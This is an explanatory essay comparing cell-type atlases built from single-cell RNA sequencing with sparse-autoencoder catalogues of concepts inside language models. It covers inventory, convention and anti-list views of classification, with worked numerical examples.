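# What cell-type atlases teach about cataloguing the concepts inside large AI models

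## How cells are sorted into types and how concepts are extracted from models

A cell-type atlas is a reference collection of the kinds of cell in an organ or a whole body, with measurements that let other laboratories recognise the same kinds in their own samples. Most atlases rest on single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each individual cell. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, so the counts show what the cell was doing when it was sampled. The best-known project, the Human Cell Atlas, began in 2016 and has collected 64.4 million cells from about 11,000 donors, according to *Harnessing single-cell omics for farmed animal improvement and human health* (Li and Fang, 2026).

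A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, turns text into numbers. Each layer computes an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each piece of text. These numbers result from training and nobody assigned them meanings, so interpretability researchers try to find out which concepts (properties a person could name) they represent. Since 2023, a popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

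Both fields begin with a large unlabelled table of numbers and end with a list of named entries. Gilpin (2025), in *The cell as a token*, noted this resemblance and suggested that people who study cell data borrow tools from language-model research, including SAEs. No comparable work covers borrowing in the other direction, from atlases to catalogues of a model's concepts, so the comparisons here beyond Gilpin's are inferences from how each procedure works.

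### From tissue to named cell types

The standard procedure has changed little in several years. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) sets it out as a tutorial, and in November 2026 Li and Fang still describe much the same steps, with newer software for many of them.

Technicians digest a piece of tissue into a suspension of loose cells, then separate the cells, often by catching each one in its own droplet. Chemicals in the droplet break the cell open and attach a short DNA sequence, called a barcode, to the material copied from its RNA. A machine can then sequence the contents of all the droplets together, and software uses the barcodes to sort the results into a count matrix, with a row for each barcode, a column for each gene, and the number of RNA copies in each entry.

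Some rows don't represent a single cell, because the droplet was empty or held two cells (a doublet). Analysts therefore begin by removing rows based on the total count, the number of genes detected and the share of RNA that comes from mitochondria. A high mitochondrial share suggests that the cell's membrane broke and the rest of its RNA leaked out. In a dataset from mouse intestine, Luecken and Theis discarded rows with fewer than 1,500 counts or fewer than 700 genes. Choosing these cut-offs takes judgement, because healthy resting cells can also have low counts and large cells can have high ones.

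Two identical cells can give different total RNA counts because the chemistry captures only some of the RNA. Analysts usually correct for this by scaling every cell to the same total and then replacing each value x with log(x + 1), so that distances between cells reflect ratios of gene activity. A human dataset can cover 25,000 genes, most of them uninformative for the tissue in question, so analysts keep the 1,000 to 5,000 whose activity varies most. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds a small number of weighted combinations of genes that capture most of the variation. For the mouse intestine, Luecken and Theis judge that further combinations add little after the fifth to seventh.

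The software links each cell to the K cells most similar to it in this compressed space, with K commonly between 5 and 100. A clustering method, typically Louvain, then divides the resulting graph into groups whose cells have more links to one another than expected from their total number of links. The analyst chooses the clustering resolution, which determines the number of groups, and names each group from its marker genes, the genes whose activity distinguishes it from the others. In the intestine data, *Tff3* marks goblet cells, which secrete mucus, and *Defa24* marks Paneth cells, which secrete antibacterial proteins.

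A small example with invented counts for six cells and three genes shows the steps. The third gene is *Actb*, which nearly every cell uses. The last two columns give the values after scaling each cell's counts to a total of 100 and taking log(x + 1).

| Cell | *Tff3* | *Defa24* | *Actb* | Total | *Tff3*, scaled and logged | *Defa24*, scaled and logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
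| B | 16 | 0 | 34 | 50 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| C | 80 | 2 | 118 | 200 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 45 | 55 | 100 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| E | 1 | 20 | 29 | 50 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| F | 2 | 100 | 98 | 200 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

In the raw counts, cell A is closer to D (distance 60) than to C (distance 70) because C yielded twice as much RNA. After scaling and taking logs, A is 0.7 from C and 5.3 from D. *Actb* is about 4 in all six cells, so the step that keeps only variable genes drops it, leaving two dimensions. With K = 2, each cell's nearest neighbours are the other two cells in its trio, so the graph splits into two triangles, A-B-C and D-E-F, which can be identified by their marker genes as goblet cells and Paneth cells.

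In real tissue, a group found by clustering need not be a cell type, meaning a named group of cells held to share an identity. Luecken and Theis therefore recommend calling these groups "cell identities". Cells of one type can form two groups when some of them are in a different cell state, a passing condition such as dividing. Laboratories may also need different levels of detail, so one may use "T cell" as a type while another wants to separate its two main subtypes.

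### Why single neurons do not serve as units

Many of a model's neurons, the individual numbers in certain layers, are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron becomes active for several unrelated things. This was a problem for early interpretability researchers, who hoped to catalogue a model's concepts by recording what activates each neuron.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave what is still the leading explanation. Suppose a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and the concept's strength as the distance along that direction. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The stored concepts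 interfere with one another, because a strong concept also registers weakly along every direction that overlaps with its own. This interference is low as long as the concepts are sparse, meaning that any given text involves few of them.

Elhage and colleagues observed this by training very small networks to compress five artificial features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

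*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out in full an even smaller case that shows why the arrangement is useful. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number h, equal to the first minus the second. If h is positive, the first feature is present, and if it is negative, the second is. When both are present they cancel, so h is zero and the readout wrongly indicates that neither is present. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, this error occurs on average once in 10,000 texts, and the readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. This requires a readout that can treat positive and negative values differently. The best linear readout recovers only half the variance, however rare the features are.

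When features far outnumber neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains this with the pigeonhole principle, since there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. But polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features can sit at right angles in two dimensions, with no superposition, and each will still activate both neurons if the pair is turned by 45 degrees relative to the neurons. Elhage and colleagues were also careful about their toy results, writing that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The features of the toy networks were known in advance, whereas in a trained language model researchers first have to estimate them.

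### From activations to named latents

An SAE is a way of making that estimate. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the activations at one chosen place in it, and train the SAE to reproduce each activation from a short list of ingredients. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard equations. In slightly lighter notation, with x for the activation, the encoder computes

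f = σ(Ex + a)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = Df + b.

Here E and D are matrices and a and b are vectors, all of them learned in training. The function σ keeps the results from going below zero; the simplest choice, known as ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, an item in the SAE's dictionary, and gives that latent's activation strength on the text in question. Each column of D is the direction of one latent. Written out, the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions:

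x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b.

Training adjusts the matrices to make the following loss small, on average, over the whole body of text:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many latents at once. S can be, for instance, the sum of the activation strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some designs add a further term to bring back latents that have stopped being active. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could reproduce activations in many ways that no one could interpret. The dictionary size, m, is the number of latents. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) notes that it is typically far larger than the number of dimensions in the activation. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active at once.

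In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, for French text, dogs and computer code, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, and a and b are zero. When the model reads "Le chien dort", French for "the dog is sleeping", it produces the activation (3, 2). The encoder computes 3 for French, 2 for dogs and (−0.6 × 3) + (−0.8 × 2) = −3.4 for code, and σ changes the −3.4 to zero. The decoder computes 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2), which matches the original activation, so the error is zero. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5.

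The same dictionary does badly on a French comment inside a computer program. With French at strength 3 and code at strength 2, the activation is (1.8, −1.6). Because of interference between the two concepts, the encoder computes a strength of 1.8 for French and only 0.2 for code, and the squared error of the reconstruction is about 2.1. If French comments are rare in the training text, the average loss stays low and training can keep the dictionary. The first number in the activation is also a polysemantic neuron. It goes up with French and down with code, so someone who looked at it alone would struggle to say what it represents.

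Real dictionaries are much bigger. Leask and colleagues used SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model whose activations have 768 dimensions.

The latents of a trained SAE, like clusters, come without names. To find out what a latent represents, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active, then either look for what the texts have in common or have a language model do so and write a description. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) publish a map of 16,384 machine-labelled latents from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. A large part of the map concerns programming, which they attribute to the training text.

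Both procedures always produce a result. Luecken and Theis clustered simulated random data and still found statistically significant marker genes for the clusters. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. So a set of clusters or a high-scoring SAE dictionary is weak evidence that the biology or the model is divided in that way.

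### What corresponds to what

Laid side by side, the procedures suggest a rough dictionary of equivalents.

| Role | In cell data | In a language model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | A cell | An activation | RNA counts are a noisy sample; anyone with the model and the text can recompute the activation |
| One coordinate | A gene | A dimension | A gene is a known molecule; a dimension often means nothing by itself |
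| One entry in the catalogue | A cell type | A latent | A cell normally gets one type; an activation is a sum of many latents |
| Grounds for the name | Marker genes | Texts on which the latent is active | Marker genes are coordinates of the data; the texts lie outside the activation |

Gilpin instead compares genes to letters, cells to words and tissues to chapters. The two mappings roughly agree about cells, since language models compute an activation for each word or word fragment. They differ about genes, because a letter is part of the text, while a dimension is part of the model's internal activations, which are what an SAE decomposes. Gilpin also notes a difference between cells and words that affects both mappings. A cell's vector depends on that cell's own RNA, while in a modern language model a word's vector depends on the words around it, so "bank" gets different activations in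 a sentence about rivers and in one about loans.

A column of a count matrix always refers to one particular gene, but in some parts of a model the dimensions of the activations are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that one could scramble those dimensions, build the reverse scrambling into the weights that follow, and have exactly the same model as before. Biologists had studied many genes for decades before anyone sequenced a single cell, so they can draw on that knowledge to name a cluster, whereas the interpreter of a latent has to guess its meaning from the text that activates it.

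Sorting cells into types also reduces the number of dimensions, while an SAE increases it. Biologists combine thousands of genes into a handful of dimensions and then produce a list of types. The largest SAE studied by Leask and colleagues expands 768 dimensions into 128 times as many latents. SAEs expand because of superposition, which has no equivalent in cell clustering.

The difference in the third row of the table weakens the comparison more than any of the points above. Clustering puts every cell in exactly one group, but the activation for "Le chien dort" belongs to both French and dogs, with no single correct category. It is therefore misleading to treat "latent" as the interpretability researcher's word for "cell type".

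### Gene programmes, the closer counterpart

Biologists have a second method, and it does write a cell as a sum. A gene programme is a set of genes that a cell switches on together for some purpose, such as dividing or coping with a lack of oxygen. Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, distinguish identity programmes, which belong to a single cell type, from activity programmes, which can run in cells of many types. They recover both with matrix factorisation. The method approximates the table of cells by genes as the product of two smaller tables. One lists how much each gene contributes to each programme, and the other lists how much each cell uses each programme. For a single cell with expression profile x this gives

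x ≈ u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + … + uₖgₖ,

where each g is a programme, each u is the cell's usage of it, and no number in either table is negative. Apart from the constant b, this is the decoder equation of an SAE.

Suppose one droplet in the six-cell example had captured cells A and D together. Its counts would be 40, 45 and 115, which, when scaled to a total of 100, lie exactly halfway between A and D. Clustering has to assign this doublet to the goblet cells or the Paneth cells, or create a new type for it. Factorisation can correctly describe it as half of each.

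Kotliar and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 simulated cells of 13 types, with 6% doublets and one activity programme running in some cells of four of the types. Because the algorithm starts from random values, repeated runs gave different answers, sometimes splitting one programme in two or merging several, so their version runs the factorisation many times and takes a consensus. With false discoveries held to 5%, it found 61% of the genes in the activity programme, compared with 56% for an idealised clustering that grouped the cells using the true answers. The gap is not large, and the cells were simulated as mixtures, which may favour a method built for mixtures. Still, even the best possible set of single labels lost some of the information in the data.

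In real tissue, how much information a single label loses depends on the cells. Kotliar and colleagues applied the method to 52,600 cells from brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory, and found 28 identity programmes and three activity programmes. Most of the cells used one programme heavily, so a single label is a fair summary of them.

T cells, a family of immune cells, are a harder case. *Reproducible single-cell annotation of programs underlying T cell subsets* (Kotliar, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) describes how clustering can hide T cell subsets by grouping cells from several of them together because they are all dividing. Kotliar, Curtis and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 46 programmes from 1.7 million T cells in seven datasets. A classifier that used the catalogue sorted cells from a new dataset into ten conventional subsets with a balanced accuracy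 of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for clustering. *A Gene-Program Architecture of Mouse T cells* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports 200 reproducible programmes in about 800,000 mouse T cells and uses them alongside cluster labels.

A latent is therefore better compared to a gene programme, and a cell type is the special case in which one term dominates the sum. This comparison is also imperfect, because catalogues of programmes have tens or hundreds of entries, far fewer than the genes they summarise, while SAE dictionaries have more entries than the dimensions they describe. Programmes also contain no negative numbers, so they cannot directly represent one programme shutting a gene down, whereas a latent's direction can point anywhere, like the one for code in the example above.

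### Why each field wants a shared list

Naming the cell types is the slow part of analysing a new tissue sample. A reference atlas, which is a combined and labelled collection of cells to compare new data against, makes it much faster. Luecken and Theis write that without an atlas, analysts rely on marker genes from the literature, and therefore on older ideas of what the cell types are. A fixed list also lets different studies describe their cells in the same terms. For example, software can estimate how much each new cell uses each of the 46 existing T-cell programmes. In simulations, this worked on small datasets where discovering the programmes afresh did not.

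Biologists cannot ask some questions without agreed cell types. Li and Fang mention a finding that genetic variants associated with migraine are more strongly concentrated in genes active in excitatory neurons in humans and monkeys than in mice. That comparison assumes that "excitatory neuron" refers to the same cell type in all three species. Lähnemann, Köster and colleagues (2020), in *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science*, call for a map of cells that reflects how tissues develop, includes continuous states as well as discrete types, lets users choose the level of detail a question needs, and records what the cells do.

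Interpretability researchers have the same practical reasons. The map by Hussein and colleagues lets a visitor search for a concept and see whether Gemma Scope has a latent for it, but the labels apply only to that dictionary. Someone who trains another SAE gets a new set of latents in a different order and has to start labelling again.

Researchers who catalogue concepts in models also have a motive that biologists mostly lack, which is safety. Elhage and colleagues argue that useful statements about a model's safety need an account that holds across everything the model might encounter. An argument that a model is safe because its catalogue has no entry for some dangerous concept therefore depends on the catalogue being complete. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that do not divide further. They note that earlier researchers conjectured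 that a large enough SAE might find such a set. Their experiments led them to doubt this and to suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

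## Three views of what a catalogue can be

Researchers in both fields disagree about whether a complete catalogue is possible, largely because they disagree about what its entries are. Their positions fall roughly into three groups. On the inventory view, cells and models really do divide into a definite set of units, and researchers can list them all with enough data. On the convention view, there are many reasonable ways to divide them, and a catalogue can only be good or bad for a particular purpose. On the anti-list view, a list is the wrong thing to produce because it leaves out what people most need to know, such as how one cell type develops from another or how a model uses its concepts. Neither field uses these names, and several of the researchers below hold parts of more than one view.

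### The inventory view

Biologists have been sorting cells into types for more than 150 years, and Regev, Teichmann and colleagues (2017) proposed in *The Human Cell Atlas* to complete the classification. They largely attributed the gaps in existing classifications to the available tools. Biologists first grouped cells by their shape under a microscope and later by the proteins they could detect, so many of the markers in use were "discovered by accident or chosen for convenience". Single-cell methods can cover all of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes at once, so biologists can define a cell type as a region of a space with one dimension per gene.

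Regev and colleagues compare the project to the Human Genome Project and describe both as attempts to build "Periodic Tables" for biology, one of cells and one of genes. This is a strong comparison because an atom's number of protons determines which element it is, so chemists cannot choose to have twice as many elements, and they know when a row of the table is full.

The roundworm *C. elegans* comes close to this ideal. It has about 1,000 cells, including 302 neurons, and according to Regev and colleagues each neuron is distinct in its ancestry, position, connections, molecules and function. The mouse retina also encouraged them, because RNA clusters for one class of neuron matched the types anatomists had already defined by shape. They did not know whether the same would hold for the roughly 100 billion neurons in the human brain.

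They are less committed to a periodic table than the phrase suggests. They decline to define "cell type", writing that "the definition should evolve based on empirical observation". They also expect to have trouble telling how close the atlas is to being complete, because nobody knows in advance how many human cell types there are. People sequencing a genome can work out how much is left because its length is fixed.

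*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar proposal for neural networks, modelled on cell biology. It cites three claims about cells made in 1839 by Theodor Schwann, one of the founders of cell theory. Two are still part of the theory, but the other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues offer three deliberately speculative claims of their own. The first is that features, by which they mean meaningful directions in a network's activation space, are the fundamental units of neural networks. The second is that features connect to form circuits, which carry out parts of the computation. The third, which they call universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks.

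Their main example is a family of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Each neuron responds to curves at a different angle. They argue that these neurons are real units because several kinds of evidence agree. Researchers can look at the photographs that activate a neuron, generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible, or rotate a curve and watch one neuron stop responding as the next one starts. They can also read the neuron's input weights and write new ones by hand that do much the same job.

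Universality matters most for a catalogue. If its strongest form holds, researchers could fill in a "periodic table of visual features" across many models. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few socially important models one at a time and hope that developers stop replacing them every year. Olah and colleagues compare this second case to a world in which every species had completely different organelles and proteins, where biologists might give up on cells in general and study only a few important species. At the time, they described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They also warned that two features can be highly correlated and still be different, such as a fur detector and a dog-body detector.

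Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied these ideas to SAEs trained on a small language model. They argue in two steps that the same features should turn up repeatedly. A feature that helps one model represent its training text probably helps other models, so they should learn it too. If two models represent the same feature, a good method should find it in both.

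SAEs with more latents tend to have narrower ones, an effect known as feature splitting, so the list of features seems to depend on how many latents the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues respond with the conjecture that an SAE with no limit on its dictionary size would find an "idealized set of features". On this account, many of these true features are close variants that point in similar directions. A small SAE has too few latents to separate them, so it covers a whole family with one broad latent. A small dictionary would then be a fair summary of the full list, much as the word "oak" covers several hundred species, and the exact dictionary size would matter less than it seems to.

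Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. They do think universality suggests that features exist beyond individual models.

The inventory view is hard to test on language models because nobody has the true list of features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that researchers use SAEs because they do not know the true features, so they cannot score an SAE against them. The training loss is only a stand-in for the goal of finding meaningful features. Biologists have a somewhat easier time testing their clusters, because they can check them against the cells' shape, position or function, none of which was used in the clustering.

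### The convention view

Suppose two biologists put the same cells into different groups, and neither grouping is a coarser version of the other. On the inventory view, at least one of them has made a mistake, but on the convention view they may just have different purposes.

This can happen even in the roundworm. Its IL1 and IL2 neurons descend from different early cells but are practically indistinguishable by their RNA, according to Domcke and Shendure (2023), in *A reference cell tree will serve science better*. A biologist studying which genes a neuron uses could treat them as one type, while one studying how the embryo develops would need to treat them as two.

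Domcke and Shendure consider six principles that biologists could use to organise cell types: history, shape, function, evolution, molecular profile and development. Existing names mix these principles. In the retina alone, some names refer to shape and position (horizontal cells), some to function (photoreceptors) and some to a scientist (Müller glia). To show how much freedom a classifier has, they cite a taxonomy of animals that the philosopher Michel Foucault quoted from a fictional Chinese encyclopedia. Its classes include animals that belong to the Emperor and animals that look like flies from a long way off. Foucault's point was that people mistake their accepted classification for objective reality, even though there are endless alternatives.

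Regev and colleagues also partly accept this view. They write that better methods will have to select the "right" features, the "right" measure of similarity and the "right" level of detail "for the question at hand", and they put "right" in quotation marks each time. A cell-type label is then a working hypothesis that biologists should expect to revise as data improve. Luecken and Theis show the same caution when they advise calling clusters "cell identities".

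In 2025, two groups of interpretability researchers studied SAEs, and neither found a single fixed list of features. Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, while Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Leask and colleagues advise matching the dictionary size to the task, but they have no method for predicting the right size and remain uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and that people should not treat it as a universal list of what the model uses.

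The way researchers train SAEs gives two reasons to expect this. One, from Paulo and Belrose, is that the loss function is nonconvex. Each possible setting of the SAE's weights is like a location in a landscape, and the loss at that setting is the height. An SAE's landscape has many separate valleys, and training from different starting values can end in different ones, each with its own dictionary. A convex landscape would be a single bowl, and training would end up equally low wherever it began.

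The penalty on active latents also rewards merging concepts, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Suppose that a model represents three colours and three shapes as six directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A dictionary with those six latents reconstructs a blue square as

x = 1 × blue + 1 × square.

If the sparsity penalty is the sum of the activation strengths, it comes to 2. A larger dictionary could have nine latents instead, one for each combination of colour and shape. The direction of the blue-square latent is the sum of the two original directions, divided by √2 so that its length is 1. The reconstruction becomes

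x = √2 × (blue + square)/√2,

and the penalty falls to √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss even though it contains no new information. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With three properties that each take ten values, there are 30 basic latents and 1,000 combinations.

This undermines the hope that ever larger dictionaries will approach the true features, since some of the added latents may only record combinations. But the inventory view is true by assumption in this example, because the model is given six true directions. The example is therefore a reason not to rely on SAEs to find the units, though a better method might still find them.

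A convention can be strict and long-lasting. Domcke and Shendure note that Linnaeus's system for naming species has resisted attempts to replace it with one based solely on molecular family trees. They attribute this partly to how well it lets biologists communicate precisely and add new species to a stable framework. The convention view makes it harder to use a catalogue to argue that a model is safe. If a dictionary is one of many possible ways to divide up a model's concepts, the lack of an entry for deception may reflect the choice of dictionary and reveal little about the model.

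### The anti-list view in biology

Domcke and Shendure think biologists should stop using the atlas and the periodic table as models and build a tree, rather than settle for any classification that is useful.

Before Linnaeus, naturalists could name the European honey bee with twelve Latin words describing a furry bee with a grayish thorax, a brownish abdomen and smooth black legs. Domcke and Shendure see the same fault in today's habit of naming cell types by combinations of marker genes, because such names describe a cell without showing how it is related to other cells.

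They have further objections to types based on clusters. Clusters can change when new data arrive, for example from another technology or another stage of development. Analysts can keep dividing clusters into smaller ones, and better data let them reliably tell more types apart. Clusters also impose borders on gradual changes. Sequencing provides "a snapshot rather than a movie", so cells that look like separate types may be at different points in one continuous process.

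A cell's history is a more stable basis for a catalogue. Every cell in the body descends by division from a single fertilised egg. In the worm *C. elegans*, the divisions follow the same pattern in every normal animal, and biologists have recorded all of them. The full name of M1, a neuron in the worm's throat, is "MS paapaaa". M1 descends from an early cell called MS, and each lowercase letter shows which daughter cell led to M1 at the next division, the anterior (front) or the posterior (rear).

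This system would not work for humans, who have trillions of cells and whose cell divisions vary from person to person. It would also obscure the similarity between cells such as IL1 and IL2. Domcke and Shendure therefore want to combine lineage with molecular measurements in what they call a consensus ontogeny, a tree that shows how a typical member of a species develops.

Their worked example is the blood cells of mice. Biologists would give the blood stem cells a genetic system that keeps making small edits to a stretch of the cells' own DNA. Daughter cells inherit these edits and add new ones, so the edits that two cells share show how closely they are related. The biologists would then read the edits and the RNA from the same cells. This ends the experiment for that animal, so they would have to repeat it in many mice of many ages. They would reconstruct a family tree of the cells in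 each mouse, using the kind of software that infers family trees of species. They would then merge these trees by grouping cells with a similar past, present and future into branch segments.

To set how fine the divisions should be, this method shows the patterns that are consistent from one individual to another and summarises the rest. It also provides names, so "Hepatocyte-A-E14-65" would be a liver cell from a mouse at embryonic day 14 that has gone 65% of the way along the branch segment hepatocyte-A. Familiar names such as "hepatocyte" would remain but refer to a specific part of the tree. Domcke and Shendure expect the tree to be stable because development repeats in every generation, so future scientists can measure the same process with better tools.

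The main weakness, as Domcke and Shendure acknowledge, is that biologists cannot use gene editing to trace lineages in developing humans. A human tree would have to combine evidence from related animals such as macaques, embryo-like models grown from stem cells, naturally occurring mutations and inference from RNA. The tree would not get rid of lists entirely, because someone would still have to decide where one branch segment ends and the next begins. They suggest leaving this to an algorithm that makes the most informative cuts, but that criterion is itself a convention.

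Language models have no obvious counterpart to cell lineage. Researchers train small and large SAEs separately, so a broad latent in a small SAE does not give rise to the narrower latents that replace it in a large one, even though they resemble a parent and its offspring. It is therefore easier to apply the criticism of flat lists to models than to apply the remedy of organizing entries by lineage.

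### The anti-list view in interpretability

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) argues in detail against relying on a list of concepts. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, separates two claims that people often conflate. The modest claim is that models represent many concepts as directions, which Smith thinks is well supported. The ambitious claim is that they represent practically everything this way. If each direction also has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation, a long enough list of directions would describe the model completely. Smith calls this the strong feature hypothesis and thinks it is probably false. Few researchers might defend it outright, but Smith argues that any plan to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one relies on it.

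Smith worries that a longer list may not bring more understanding. In the extreme case, an SAE could have a separate latent for every item in its training data, which would make reconstruction easy but explain nothing. Smith compares this to a Borges story about a man with a perfect memory who invents a counting system in which the numbers have unrelated names. Regev and colleagues warn the makers of cell atlases with a different Borges story, in which an empire's mapmakers produce a map as large as the empire and it proves useless.

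A list of any length might also miss things. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions. If a language model keeps a similar count internally, the count would matter to the computation without corresponding to anything in the text that the model reads or writes. Researchers who name latents by looking at the texts that activate them would struggle to recognise it. A latent can also have a broader role than those texts suggest. In small models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most strongly pointed to something more specific.

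Some of a system's knowledge may have no entry in a catalogue. The chess program AlphaZero can choose a move because it has searched a huge number of continuations and this move came out best on average. No single part of the program has to contain the reason, so a full list of AlphaZero's explicit concepts might not explain the move. Smith follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling such knowledge tacit.

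This example is weaker evidence about language models than about chess programs, because AlphaZero's designers built the search into it. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of that kind inside a language model. So tacit knowledge is possible, but how much of it language models have is an open question. Smith also thinks catalogues are useful for some purposes. A researcher needs only one entry to show that a model represents something dangerous. Smith's objections matter when the researcher wants to guarantee that the model represents nothing dangerous, because that requires a complete list.

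Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, make a more general argument from the philosophy of science. Their subject is AI for scientific discovery, but their account of explanation bears on catalogues too. To explain something, they say, is to find a small collection of reusable mechanisms that accounts for a large collection of observations. They define a mechanism as

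m = (V, f),

where V is a set of entities with their properties and f is the activity through which the entities change. In these terms, a flat list of cell types or latents gives V and omits f.

Other researchers object to listing everything on practical grounds. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now favours proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety problem. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develops more complex ones only if those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued for this approach the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

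A few months earlier, Nanda had given an interview to the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. According to Wiblin, the interviewer, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda also described himself as "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen concept in a model's activations, so it does not require a catalogue of all the others.

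A probe can only look for a concept that someone has already thought of. Bricken and colleagues make a related case for dictionaries, arguing that many interpretability methods look for what researchers already expect, whereas an SAE can reveal distinctions that nobody had thought of. A list may therefore be most valuable early in an investigation, before researchers know what to ask.

### Four testable disagreements

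The three views lead to different expectations about four things researchers can investigate. Some entries below follow directly from a view, while others are inferences about what its supporters should expect.

| Question | Inventory view | Convention view | Anti-list view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a best level of detail? | Yes; with enough data, the list stops growing | No; it depends on the task | Only if something outside the list sets it, such as development |
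| Do the same units recur across sources? | Yes, across laboratories, training runs and models | Only as far as the methods and settings match | Less reliably than the processes behind them |
| Are the names accurate? | Yes, in every context, once the data are good enough | Accurate enough for some purposes | Often not, because a unit's role depends on its context |
| Do the units have causal effects? | Yes, and the effects fit the names | Some do, depending on how the catalogue divides things | Yes, but many effects come from units acting together |

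Smith wrote in a reply to a reader that if there is a true set of features, SAEs that are large enough or tuned well enough should converge on it, perhaps with an abrupt change in their scores near the right size. Steady improvement without such a change would favour the convention view, but only weakly, because the true list could be longer than any dictionary yet trained. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture is about a dictionary of unlimited size, so no finite experiment can strictly refute it. Domcke and Shendure's rule is easier to test, because biologists can check whether a proposed division is consistent between individuals.

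Both recurrence and its absence are ambiguous evidence. Two laboratories that use the same chemistry and software can make the same mistake, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that recurring latents could be artifacts that the SAE method consistently produces. Agreement between different methods is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between repeats of one method. When a latent from one model has no match in another, the second model may never have learned the concept, or the SAE may have missed it. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same model rules out the first explanation. If they disagree, either the method is unreliable or there is no single list of concepts to find.

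Bad names alone do not refute the inventory view, because a biologist can give a real cell type a misleading name. They count against it only if better data and more careful labelling do not improve them. Smith's argument about internal counters suggests looking at latents that serve an intermediate step of a computation, where names based on example texts should be least accurate. A reader of Smith's essay added that existing techniques may be unable to distinguish a concept the model does not store as a direction from one it does store that way but people cannot interpret.

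Causal tests need a comparison, because a large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will alter what it writes. An effect is informative if it is specific to the named concept, so Bricken and colleagues require that the effect of changing a feature be consistent with the description of what activates it. Biologists can run similar tests by switching genes off or adding drugs. Fleck, Camp and Treutlein (2023), in *What is a cell type?*, propose that cell atlases should next chart such perturbations in human model systems. Tacit knowledge would be the hardest to test this way, since there may be no single entry to change.

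## How finely to divide cells

Clustering software can divide the same cells into five groups or fifty, depending on a setting called the clustering resolution. Analysts usually try several values, keep the one whose groups match their intuition about the tissue, and often merge or split some groups by hand afterwards (Sant, Mucke and Corces, 2025, *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data*). Two analysts can therefore report different numbers of cell types from one dataset. On the inventory view, one of those numbers should be closer to the truth, so it matters whether the data can determine which resolution to use.

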